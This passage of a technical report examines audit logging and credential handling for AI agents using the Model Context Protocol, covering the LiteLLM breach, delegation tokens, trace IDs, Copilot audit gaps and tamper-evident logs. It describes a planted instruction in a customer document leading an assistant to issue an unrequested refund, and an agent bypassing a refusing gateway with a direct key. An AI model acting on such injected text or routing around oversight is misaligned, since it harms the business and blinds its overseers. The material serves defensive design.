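In an initial account that it later partly corrected, LiteLLM said that the attacker had found the GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM deployment. It had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes include a user's GitHub command-line token in a response, and the gateway would save that token if it logged responses. If that part of the account is right, the attack combined weaknesses from both sides of the dispute over command-line tools, because an agent could read the developer's login on the computer and a central server kept a copy of it.

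The attacker used one engineer's GitHub account to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it and a third to delete records of what had happened. Requiring two people to approve a release gives little protection if one attacker has both their tokens. LiteLLM confirmed in its incident reports that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

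The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and in the public container images for just over two and a half hours. This time the official images were affected, but enterprise customers who used the private registry were not. The malware looked for cloud credentials, login files for coding agents and the credentials stored in the databases of LiteLLM gateways. Researchers learned this from the code, which shows what the malware tried to take but not how much it got.

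This is the closest available test of an agent gateway, but an imperfect one. Many of the credentials in LiteLLM deployments are keys for model providers, not for tools that issue refunds or delete databases. The attackers also succeeded through the software's release process, which could happen to a program that does no mediation. The gateway changed how many credentials one bad installation could reach.

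In March 2026, LiteLLM found a bug that caused a similar exposure without an attacker. Some of its safety checks could copy whole request headers, including plain-text API keys, into usage logs and monitoring data, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them. A gateway has to remove credentials from what it records so that nobody can steal them from its logs.

### Concentrated or scattered credentials

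Keys scattered across agents often leak. GitGuardian found thousands of them in public MCP configuration files, and each owner has to notice the leak and revoke the key. A central server is easier to protect and monitor, but an attacker who breaks into it may get every key it holds at once.

A simple calculation shows when this trade is worth making. Suppose 200 employees' computers each have a 1% chance of leaking a key in a year, independently of one another. If all of them have a copy of the same payment key, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

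```text
1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%
```

Moving that key to a server with the same 1% chance of a leak reduces the risk from 87% to 1%. The shop's payment key is a case like this, so the argument for taking it off employees' computers is very strong, even if the server is a much more attractive target and its true risk is several times higher than 1%.

If each employee has a different key instead, an average of two of the 200 keys leak each year. A server that holds all 200 and has a 1% chance each year of leaking them together also loses two a year on average, but it loses none in most years and all 200 in about one year out of a hundred. Whether that is better depends on how well the company protects the server and whether it could survive losing every key at once. These numbers are invented, and real leaks aren't independent, since one piece of malware can infect many laptops.

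Credentials are harder to protect when an outside service holds them. Drift held tokens for hundreds of companies, and a customer that protected its own systems perfectly still depended on the security of Salesloft's GitHub account. Attackers also have more reason to break into such a service than into a single company's server. A company that uses an outside service should give it tokens with as little access as possible and know how to revoke them without the service's help.

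Central sign-in carries a related risk, even though the identity provider doesn't hold the upstream keys. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, cited in Krebs on Security, coined the term "authorization sprawl" for attackers using a person's legitimate access to move between connected systems. If Enterprise-Managed Authorization connects Ana's assistant to every server her role allows, someone who takes over her sign-in may get all those connections too. The shop can revoke them from one place, but it should also keep each role's list of servers short.

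A company can centralise its checks without putting every credential on the same server. The gateway can authenticate Ana, apply rules and record the call, while the refund server keeps the payment key and the email server keeps the email credential. An attacker who took control of the gateway couldn't copy the payment key and keep using it after the shop shut them out. They could still send refund calls through the gateway while they controlled it, so the refund server would need its own limits.

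## What an audit record needs in order to attribute an action

Two months after Ana's refund, the shop's accountant finds a refund for order 1143 that nobody remembers approving. To find out what happened, she needs an audit record, an entry that describes one action in enough detail for someone who wasn't there to tell who took it, for whom, and under which permission.

Software also writes other records that people call logs. The refund server might write a debugging message such as "payment API timed out, retrying", which helps developers find faults and which they can switch off. A performance trace times each step of a request, so an engineer can see that the payment company took 800 milliseconds to reply. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find slow steps but doesn't help if the disputed refund isn't in the sample.

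A transcript contains the model's input and output text. It is the best evidence of what Ana asked for, but weak evidence of what happened next, because a model can write that a refund went through when the payment company refused it.

### A record of the refund, field by field

The shop's refund server is the best program to write the main record, because it checks Ana's token, applies the shop's rules and receives the payment company's answer. For order 1142, it might write this:

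```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T10:01:02Z",
  "person": "ana",
  "client": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "agent_claimed": "support-assistant 1.0",
  "tool": "refund_order",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "1142" },
  "permission": { "scope": "refunds:write", "token_hash": "9b41f0..." },
  "decision": { "outcome": "allowed", "rule": "refund-limit-v3" },
  "result": { "status": "refunded", "refund_id": "re_5509", "amount": 4900 },
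  "trace_claimed": "7c1e5a90d24b4f6f8e03b6a1c9d27e54"
}
```

The server has good evidence for some of these fields and has merely copied others from the client's message:

| Field | Where the server gets it | Verified or claimed? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Its own clock | Verified, if the clock is right |
| Person | The access token | Verified: the authorization server issued the token for Ana |
| Client | The access token | Verified if the client is a website, weaker for a desktop application |
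| Agent | The name in the message's `_meta` block | Claimed |
| Tool and arguments | The message | Verified as what the server received and acted on |
| Permission | The access token | Verified |
| Decision | The server's own check | Verified |
| Result | The payment company's response | Verified as the company's answer |
| Trace ID | The message's `_meta` block | Claimed |

The "person" field may not name the person who acted, even when the server has verified it. If a thief uses Ana's bearer token, the server will correctly verify the token and write her name in the record. The field identifies the person whose authority the caller used.

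The agent's name is even weaker evidence, because the client supplies it with each request and nobody checks it. The Model Context Protocol release announcement calls it "client identity", which makes it sound more reliable than it is. The Model Context Protocol specification lists logging among the field's intended uses, and the name is worth logging, for example to find every refund from a faulty version of an honest client. A label such as `agent_claimed` reminds the investigator that the name is unverified.

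The server records a hash of the access token rather than the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use the token to issue refunds. The accountant can still use the hash to find every other call made with the same token. The decision field includes the version of the rule, because the shop may have changed its refund limit by the time anyone investigates. The server should also record the calls it refuses, since a series of refused refunds can be the first sign that someone is testing the limits.

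Arguments are harder to record because they may contain personal data. A server can store a digest instead, but an investigator can use a digest only to confirm a value she already has. Unless the server mixes a secret key into the hash, anyone with the log could also recover short values by guessing, for example by hashing every order number from 1 to 100,000 and seeing which one matches. For the refund, the shop should store the order number itself. A digest makes more sense for the text of an email, if the shop keeps the email elsewhere.

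Otsuka and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem. Investigators need to link events across agents and over time, but privacy requires keeping those same events unlinked. Otsuka's team found no framework that does both.

### Did Ana act, or did her agent?

Suppose Ana's AI assistant controls her browser and issues a refund on the payment company's website, where she is already signed in. The company's log will show that Ana issued it. This is *impersonation*, meaning the agent uses Ana's identity and nothing in the credential distinguishes it from her. If she later denies issuing the refund, the log can't show whether she or the agent did it.

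With *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential identifies both Ana and the agent. An ordinary OAuth token usually identifies Ana and the client application, but that may not be enough to identify the agent, because one application can run many agents with different instructions and tools under the same client ID.

RFC 8693, the internet standard for exchanging one OAuth token for another, defines a claim called `act` (for "actor") that identifies the party acting for the user. The assistant sends the authorization server Ana's token and a token of its own. The authorization server checks both, decides whether this agent may act for Ana, and issues a new token:

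```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://mcp.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:write",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" }
}
```

The refund server can now record that the support assistant acted for Ana. Both names come from a token that the authorization server signed, so the agent field in the record changes from claimed to verified. This works only if the assistant sends its own token along with Ana's. RFC 8693 also allows an exchange with only Ana's token, which may produce a token without an `act` claim, and that is impersonation again.

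Now suppose that the assistant hands refunds to a second, more specialised agent. The refund agent goes through its own exchange, and the authorization server puts one `act` claim inside another:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://mcp.shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" }
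  }
}
```

The outer claim identifies the agent acting now, and the inner claim identifies the agent that passed it the work. Under RFC 8693, a server must ignore the inner claim when deciding whether to allow a call. The inner claim is informational, so its main use is in audit records.

A shortcut at any step can break the chain. If the refund agent uses the assistant's own token, passed to it by the assistant, the record will show the assistant as the actor. If the refund agent signs in with its own credentials and no token from Ana, the record will omit her. If the refund server calls the payment company with a shared key, the chain ends at the refund server. The last case is probably the most common, since many MCP servers rely on static keys for upstream services.

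Many companies don't give agents their own identities, let alone record a chain. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells API management software, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, and the rest used credentials inherited from people. Logs of actions taken with inherited credentials would generally show only the person, while logs of actions taken with shared keys might show neither the person nor the agent.

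Actions delegated across companies are even harder to attribute. Otsuka and colleagues write that no deployed protocol can cryptographically prove which person authorised which agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth step of a chain. Nested `act` claims don't provide this proof, because only the authorization server signs the token. The support assistant never signs a statement that it passed the work on, so anyone reading the chain has to trust the authorization server's account of it. That trust is reasonable inside the shop, but a supplier with its own authorization server may have no reason to trust the shop's server, or any way to interpret the names in its tokens.

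Each delegation should also narrow the permissions, as in the example, where the refund agent can issue refunds but can't look up orders. According to Otsuka and colleagues, services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions across steps, so a recipient can't automatically check that the permissions were narrowed. The `act` claim doesn't help because it lists earlier actors without their permissions.

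### Joining the records of one request

The host recorded Ana's message, the gateway and the refund server recorded the tool call, and the payment company recorded a refund from the shop's account. To link these records, the accountant needs something they all have in common.

The `id` in a JSON-RPC message is not enough to identify a request in an audit log. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, it only has to differ from the `id` of the same client's other unanswered requests, so the number 7 could appear many times a day. Anyone who used MCP's old session IDs to group log entries also needs a new identifier for that purpose.

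W3C Trace Context, a web standard, provides one, and OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open-source tools for collecting traces and logs, supports it. When Ana sends her request, the host generates a random trace ID. The client then adds it to the `_meta` block of each tool call that follows from the request:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90d24b4f6f8e03b6a1c9d27e54-a1f04c7be29d3358-01"
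}
```

The first part is the format version, and the long second part is the trace ID. The third part identifies the step that sent this message. The last part contains flags, and `01` means the sender may have recorded the trace. Each program that passes the work on keeps the trace ID and replaces the third part with an identifier for its own step, so an investigator can also reconstruct which step led to which.

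| Record from | What it adds | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Ana's message, the documents the assistant read and the calls the model produced | Trace ID |
| Gateway | The rules it applied and any calls it blocked | Trace ID |
| Refund server | The verified token, the order, the decision and the payment company's answer | Trace ID |
| Payment company | The account that paid, the key the server used and the final status of the refund | The payment company's own refund ID |

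The refund server's record includes the payment company's identifier, `re_5509`, because the payment company may not store the shop's trace ID.

The accountant can use the refund ID on the payment for order 1143 to find the refund server's record, then use the trace ID in that record to find the rest. She sees that the refunds for 1142 and 1143 belong to the same trace. The host's record shows that Ana asked only for order 1142, and that the assistant then read a customer's document containing an instruction to refund 1143 as well. Without the host's record, every verified field would have pointed to Ana and her assistant, and nothing would have explained the second refund. The shop therefore has to ensure that the host keeps that record and that the accountant can read it, which may be difficult if another company runs the host.

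A trace ID helps find records but isn't evidence of who acted. Any client can invent one or copy someone else's, so an attacker could put Ana's trace ID on a refund unrelated to her request. The accountant should also check that the tokens match.

MCP standardises only a small part of this. The specification reserves three names in the `_meta` block: `traceparent`, `tracestate` for vendors' own tracing data, and `baggage` for other values passed between programs. If a client sends them, their values must follow the W3C formats. MCP doesn't require the client to send them or the server to record them.

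The Model Context Protocol normally calls for a prefix on trace field names, but the proposal that made an exception explains that the C# SDK and other software already used the names without one. If some developers had added a prefix and others hadn't, their traces would no longer have connected. Putting the values inside the message lets them work with local servers, whose messages have no headers.

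### MCP's Logging feature

Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes an MCP feature that lets a server send messages to a client while handling a request, such as an error about a failed database connection. These messages are not an audit log. The server must not send any unless the client asks for them in that request, and it may send none even then. The client can save or discard them.

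The content rules would also interfere with an audit record. Log messages must not contain personal identifying information, which is sensible for messages sent to clients, but an audit record has to identify people to attribute actions to them. A server that sent "Ana refunded order 1142" would break the rules.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecated its logging feature. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that the feature duplicated mature tools and added work for every client or server developer. Local servers can write to their standard error output instead, and OpenTelemetry can collect structured data from any server. According to Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, the maintainers could remove the feature on 28 July 2027 at the earliest. Nothing in the protocol replaces it, according to the protocol's documentation for Python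 developers.

In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, written for the privacy association IAPP in September 2026, software engineer Duraphe criticises MCP for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. He welcomes Enterprise-Managed Authorization as a real improvement in deciding which agents may reach which systems. But he thinks most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, and only learn otherwise during an incident.

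The criticism is accurate about audit records, since MCP doesn't define their fields or require anyone to keep them. It is a little too strong on tracing, because the protocol now specifies how to pass a trace ID, though using one is optional.

Van Gent wrote five months before Duraphe, but the proposal contains the best argument against Duraphe's position: logging already has good tools, and a protocol for calling tools should stay small. This justifies removing a channel for debugging messages, but it is less convincing for audit records. OpenTelemetry can carry a record from the refund server to a central store, but it doesn't determine whether the record includes Ana, the permission or the shop's decision. If every vendor chooses its own fields, a company with twenty tool servers has to translate among twenty formats. A short standard list of fields would help, and it could be an optional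 MCP extension that adds nothing to the core protocol.

### Tying each call to its permission

Otsuka and colleagues list six authorization failures in MCP, two of which directly affect attribution. Records of tool calls are scattered across separate logs with no trail back to the user's request, and a call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that justified it. The other four concern access: an agent that has signed in can use every tool on the server, tools share the server's privileges, which leaves them open to confused-deputy attacks, a compromised server exposes all of its tools, and agents can see tools they have no reason to know about.

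Some of this applies more to carelessly built servers than to MCP itself. For instance, a server can require a different scope for each tool, so signing in doesn't have to grant access to all of them. Trace IDs can connect the scattered records if every program uses them.

The missing link to a permission is more serious, though OAuth can supply part of it. When Ana's assistant uses OAuth, the token is verifiable evidence that she or her company let this client issue refunds, but not that she wanted order 1143 refunded. Rich Authorization Requests can express a permission to refund only order 1142, so the record of that refund could cite a permission that matched it exactly.

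Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose a more ambitious solution. Their extension of MCP would add a "security context" to every tool call. For the refund, part of it might look like this:

```json
"securityContext": {
  "callChainId": "CC-2026-10-07-00001142",
  "authnAssertionId": "AA-51C9",
  "delegatorChain": [
    { "subjectId": "ANA", "subjectType": "user" },
    { "subjectId": "SUPPORT-ASSISTANT", "subjectType": "agent" }
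  ],
  "riskLevel": "medium",
  "dataSensitivity": "internal",
  "policyRef": "REFUND-POLICY"
}
```

The call chain ID serves as a trace ID. The assertion ID identifies the check that authenticated the caller, the delegator chain lists each party from Ana to the current agent, and the policy reference identifies the rules that apply.

Every user, agent, server and data source must first register and receive a 32-character identity code. When a call arrives, the tool server sends the security context to a policy engine, which permits the call, denies it, or permits it with conditions such as hiding personal data in the result. The tool server then writes and signs an audit record that includes the decision, and gives the agent a reference to the record. Each tool's description specifies what the record must contain and how long to keep it, which is at least 365 days in the paper's example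 of a sales query.

This covers nearly every field in the refund record and would replace several claims with verified values. But Hou and colleagues haven't tested it. They say they demonstrate its effectiveness, but their only evidence is one written walk-through and a table that matches known risks to parts of the design. They offer no measurements and leave reference implementations to future work, so it is unknown how much delay the policy check would add or whether companies could agree on a shared registry.

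The design also ties the security context to a session between the two parties, but MCP removed sessions five months after the paper appeared. Developers could probably adapt the design, since each call already carries the context.

Hou and colleagues list prompt injection among the risks that SMCP reduces, but a policy that lets support staff refund any order would still permit the refund for order 1143. The signature on the audit record shows that the refund server wrote it, but an attacker who controlled that server could sign a false record.

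### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

No official body has yet published a binding list of fields for agents' audit records. In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US federal standards agency, published a concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues report that one of its five focus areas is non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party can't credibly deny an action later. They found no implementation guidance in the paper. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on agent standards the same month.

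Non-repudiation needs care when a person acts through an agent, because Ana's client could sign a refund request and Ana could still truthfully deny that she wanted the refund. A useful standard would have to separate evidence about the software that sent a request from evidence about the person's decision.

The EU AI Act's binding rules on records apply only to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

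These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Ana's refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 12 of the EU AI Act wouldn't require the shop to log its calls. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered. But Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't expressly require a record of which agent acted, for whom or under which permission. A company could arguably comply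 with logs that show how its system performed and still be unable to attribute a particular tool call.

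## When a central log is complete and can be trusted

The accountant investigating the refund for order 1143 needs records with the right fields, but she also needs to know whether every refund has a record (*completeness*), whether anyone has changed the records since they were written (*tamper evidence*), and whether they were accurate when written (*truthfulness*). A log can have any two of these properties without the third.

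Suppose the refund server accurately records the refund for order 1142 and makes the record tamper-evident, so that any later change would show. If the assistant refunds order 1143 with an old copy of the payment key on Ana's laptop, the server never receives that request, and the log is incomplete even though everything in it is accurate.

Now suppose both refunds go through the server, which records them in an ordinary database table. The log is complete and accurate today, but an administrator could delete the row for order 1143 tomorrow without leaving a trace. The accountant therefore can't rule out that someone has already deleted other rows.

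Finally, the server might record both refunds and protect both records, but write "refunded" as soon as it sends each request to the payment company. If the company then rejects the refund for order 1143, the log is complete and unaltered, but one entry is false.

### Four premises behind a central log

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend enforcing security rules for agents at a single gateway, partly so that companies can audit actions from end to end. Hou and colleagues likewise write that SMCP, their proposed extension of MCP, keeps complete audit logs. The conclusion that a central log shows what an agent did depends on four premises:

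1. Every action the agent takes passes the point where logging happens.
2. The software at that point records every action that passes.
3. Nobody changes or deletes a record afterwards.
4. Each record describes what happened, not only what the agent requested.

An agent with a shell and a key can make the first premise false by calling the payment company directly. If it does so after the gateway has refused a refund, the central log will record the refused refund but not the one that succeeded. SMCP's logs would have the same gap, because they cover only calls made through SMCP.

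Recording can fail because of a bug, a full disk or an administrator who switches it off. The server might also crash after making a refund but before recording it. The server can make such a crash visible by writing one record before it calls the payment company and another afterwards. An investigator who finds only the first record knows to ask the payment company what happened.

A central log can also be incomplete because of billing settings. According to Microsoft's documentation, its audit service covers Microsoft's own AI assistants whenever a customer has auditing turned on. For AI applications from other companies, the customer must also enable pay-as-you-go billing, and the service keeps those records for 180 days.

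Anyone with enough access to the log's storage can make the third premise false. In the October attack on LiteLLM, for example, the attacker used one of the stolen accounts to delete records of what had happened.

The fourth premise fails when a record stops at the request or at an early response. The payment company might accept a refund at first and reject it an hour later. A gateway has even less information, because it depends on the result the tool server reports, and a faulty server can report a refund that never happened.

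Even if all four premises are true, an attack may go unnoticed. Errico and colleagues point out that logs may not reveal attacks that resemble normal use. For example, a refund caused by a planted instruction looks like any other refund.

### The files missing from Copilot's audit records

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. When it reads files to answer a user, the audit record should list them. Microsoft's documentation describes a field that references all the resources Copilot accessed for the request.

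On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman found that Copilot sometimes used a file without the audit log showing it, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He came across the problem by chance while testing a product that relied on the log, then found that a user could also cause it deliberately. An employee could therefore have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving a record of which ones.

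Accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio calls the log empty, while heise's *AI assistant* reports that Copilot produced an empty log entry. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the audit event didn't capture the file's name. The last two accounts are consistent and suggest that the log listed every conversation but not every file read. A company that wants a complete log therefore has to decide first which actions the log must cover.

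Microsoft's response is known mainly from Korman's account. Microsoft began reproducing the problem on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August. It rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical" and didn't give it an entry in the CVE catalogue, because customers had nothing to install. On 14 August, it told him it had no plans to notify customers.

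Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix and found that the audit record now included the files Copilot had reviewed. This is independent confirmation of the fix, but only for one request.

Microsoft's reason for not issuing a CVE entry is sound for the repair, but it doesn't cover the old records. A company that had used the log to check who read a file needed to know that a missing name didn't prove that person hadn't read it. Pistachio argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August probably has an incorrect log. That is plausible, since Korman found the problem by accident, but he gives no figure for how often it happened. The gap may also have lasted a long time, since heise reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

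### Testing a log for missing records

The monitoring company Datadog found a similar problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August and September 2025, the audit log omitted changes to an agent's sign-in settings and conversation logging, and didn't record when an agent was shared or published, although Microsoft's documentation listed all four as logged. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without either change appearing in the audit log.

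Microsoft fixed the problem, and in October Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change produced records. In November, records for two of them were missing again. Those records were still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. The cause is therefore unknown, and the fault may affect only some customers.

Datadog's method is simple enough for any customer to copy. The researchers made changes that should have produced records, waited 24 hours and searched the log for them. The November result is a good reason to repeat such tests regularly. But such a test reveals only the gaps that the tester happens to trigger, and it could easily have missed the one Korman found.

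Datadog Security Labs suggests searching sign-in logs to see who was using Copilot Studio during the period without records. These logs can narrow down the suspects, but they don't show what each person changed.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash chain makes changes to existing records visible. It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

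```text
hash 1 = SHA-256(start value, 1, "ana refunded order 1142, $49")
hash 2 = SHA-256(hash 1,      2, "ana refunded order 1143, $80")
hash 3 = SHA-256(hash 2,      3, "ben refunded order 1150, $15")
```

Suppose an administrator wants to hide the size of the refund for order 1143 and changes $80 to $8 in the second record. The result depends on how much else the administrator changes:

| What the administrator does | What someone checking the chain finds |
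|---|---|
| Changes record 2 only | Hash 2 doesn't match record 2 |
| Also recalculates hash 2 | Hash 3 doesn't match, because the server calculated it from the old hash 2 |
| Also recalculates hash 3 | No error, unless the checker has kept the old hash 3 |

Deleting the last record also leaves a valid but shorter chain, and again only someone who knows the old hash 3 can detect the deletion.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls, records every authentication result and decision about a tool in a chain like this. Its checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break, distinguishing a missing number from an altered record or a wrong previous hash. Someone with enough access could rewrite the whole table, so it can also provide the latest hash for storage outside the system.

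### How a Merkle tree proves that a record is present

A chain is slow to check. An auditor who trusts only the latest hash has to recalculate every link between the record in question and the end of the log. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With four records, it looks like this:

```text
                 root
               /      \
           left        right
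          /    \      /     \
         a      b    c       d
         |      |    |       |
record:  1      2    3       4
```

`a` and `b` are the hashes of records 1 and 2, `left` is the hash of `a` and `b` together, and the root is the hash of `left` and `right` together. To prove that the log contains record 2, the log's operator gives the auditor that record, `a`, and `right`. The auditor hashes the record to get `b`, hashes `a` and `b` together to get `left`, and then hashes `left` and `right` together. If the result equals the root that the auditor already trusts, the record is in the log.

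Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For about a million records, the proof is still very small:

```text
2^20 = 1,048,576 records
20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes
```

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared a hash chain with their tree for a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was present might take 800 MB of data with the hash chain, while the tree needed 3 KB.

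A Merkle tree can also show that a log has only grown. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such proofs for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Suppose an auditor kept the root of the four-record tree, and the log now has seven records. The new root is the hash of the old root and one other hash, which covers records 5 to 7. With that one hash, the auditor can confirm that the first four records haven't changed. Other sizes can require more hashes, but the proof for a log of 1,048,576 records never needs more than 21.

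Laurie and colleagues also add one byte to the front of a record before hashing it, and a different byte to the front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise, someone could try to pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

### What tamper evidence costs

Several recent papers apply these structures to AI agents, and the available measurements suggest that the hashing takes little time. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a software library for recording AI workflows, measured about 44,600 chained records per second on one processor core, or about 22 microseconds per record. A model's response or a document search typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

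In the same test, chained recording took 93 times as long as recording without protection. The ratio is so high because the unprotected version only added entries to a list in memory, which takes almost no time. A real log also has to write its records to disk or send them over a network, with or without a chain.

Signatures take more computation. On 2009 hardware, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one core, and 10,500 when they moved the signing elsewhere. Even the slower rate is less than a millisecond per event, so the shop would have to process a very large number of refunds before speed became a good reason to leave out tamper evidence.

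*Right to History* (2026) proposes using Merkle trees to record agents' actions at the operating-system level. Recording there could capture a shell command that never reaches a gateway, but it would still miss the actions of an agent running on another computer.

### Why the log needs an outside witness

An administrator who controls the whole log can change the record for order 1143, recalculate all the hashes that depend on it and present a new root. Every check inside the log would then pass. Others can detect the change only if someone outside the administrator's control has kept an earlier root.

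For example, the shop could send its latest root to its accounting firm every hour. The root is only 32 bytes, and the firm doesn't need any customer data. If the administrator rewrites the record a week later, the shop can no longer prove that the new log extends the one the firm knows about. The administrator can still change records written since the last root was sent, so sending roots more often leaves less time for this.

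The witness also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach stress that nobody can detect tampering unless someone examines the log. If the accounting firm files the roots away and never asks for a proof, the roots can serve as evidence in a later investigation, but the firm won't be able to warn anyone of tampering before then.

A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Each version would be consistent with the roots its auditor had seen. Laurie and colleagues warn that the checks in their specification don't prevent this, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the operator publish each root where everyone can see it.

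*aiAuthZ* suggests keeping the latest hash in storage that doesn't allow changes, or in a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed recording system for agents, uses a blockchain. For the refunds, emailing the hash to an accounting firm that keeps its emails would probably do nearly as well, because the main requirement is that the shop's administrator can't alter the witness's copy.

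### Records that nobody wrote

If the assistant refunds order 1143 with the old key on Ana's laptop, the refund never enters the tree, and every root the accounting firm holds will still be consistent with the next. Sequence numbers don't reveal the missing refund either, because the server gives the next number to the next refund it handles, which leaves no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and aims only to protect the events that reach the recorder.

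Merkle trees and similar structures protect false records as well as true ones. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client "could insert garbage", which the log would preserve. If Microsoft had put Copilot's incomplete log entries in a Merkle tree, the entries would have passed every integrity check.

Certificate Transparency tackles missing records by giving issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers and other programs to eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log. The equivalent for refunds would be a payment company that refuses to pay until it sees proof of a log entry.

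That would require the payment company's cooperation. The shop can have its own server record each refund before requesting it, but this doesn't cover refunds that bypass the server.

### Keeping personal data and secrets out of the log

A more detailed log is more useful to investigators, but also to attackers. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives this as one reason Microsoft's audit log leaves out the text of users' prompts. Otherwise, an attacker who took over an administrator's account could search the log for confidential data. Microsoft's records instead identify each prompt and response by a message ID, so an investigator has to find the text elsewhere.

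When a logged event lacks its prompt, it can be hard to tell whether the text is missing or only hidden. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, explains that either Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, never received the text, or the viewer doesn't have permission to read it. An investigator should find out which before concluding that the evidence doesn't exist.

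API keys and tokens don't belong in the log, as LiteLLM's leaks showed. Tamper evidence makes this mistake harder to correct, because deleting a key from an old record breaks the hash chain just as deleting evidence would. The server should therefore remove secrets before it calculates the hash.

Personal data is different, because the shop may need it now and have to delete it later. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content and stores it separately from the hashed fields, which include the decision and a digest of the content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, marks the record as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies, and the record still shows what the system decided.

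For short values such as order numbers, the digest also needs a secret key, or someone could still recover the erased content by guessing.

The shop should also record who reads the log. Microsoft recently made this easier in its own software by adding two events that track who opens Purview's tools (Redmond, 2026, *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions*).

Keeping records also creates legal risk. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave about lawsuits involving companies that use Copilot. If a record shows that Copilot opened a file for an employee, even briefly, the other side may demand that file. The shop should therefore decide how long it needs each kind of record instead of keeping everything indefinitely.

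### One central log or several separate ones

With one central log, the accountant can search every agent's actions in one place, using one format and one clock. But an intruder can read the whole log, its administrator can rewrite it, and a bug in it can leave the same gap in every agent's history.

Separate logs are harder to search. Their clocks may differ by a few seconds, their fields may have different names, and one system may delete its records before another does. Trace identifiers help match entries only if every system stored them.

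The advantage of separate logs is that each can reveal a gap in the others. Suppose the gateway and the refund server keep their own logs, and the payment company provides a list of refunds. The accountant can compare the three:

| Gateway's log | Refund server's log | Payment company's list | What the accountant should suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Present | Present | A caller bypassed the gateway, or the gateway failed to record the call |
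| Missing | Missing | Present | Someone used the payment key directly or made the refund on the payment company's website |
| Present | Missing | Present | The refund server failed to write its record, or someone deleted it |
| Present | Present | Missing | The refund failed or is still pending |

She should match individual refund IDs, not just totals, because one missing refund and one duplicate would cancel out. Some differences will be harmless, such as a refund issued just before midnight that appears on the next day's list.

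This works only if the logs don't share a weakness. Copilot interactions, for example, also leave compliance records in the user's mailbox. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros examined those records after the fix and found a list of the files Copilot had consulted, apparently because Microsoft had changed what it stored there. The mailbox records may therefore have lacked the same file names before the fix. The payment company's list is a much better check on the shop's log, because a different company keeps it and needs it for its own accounts.

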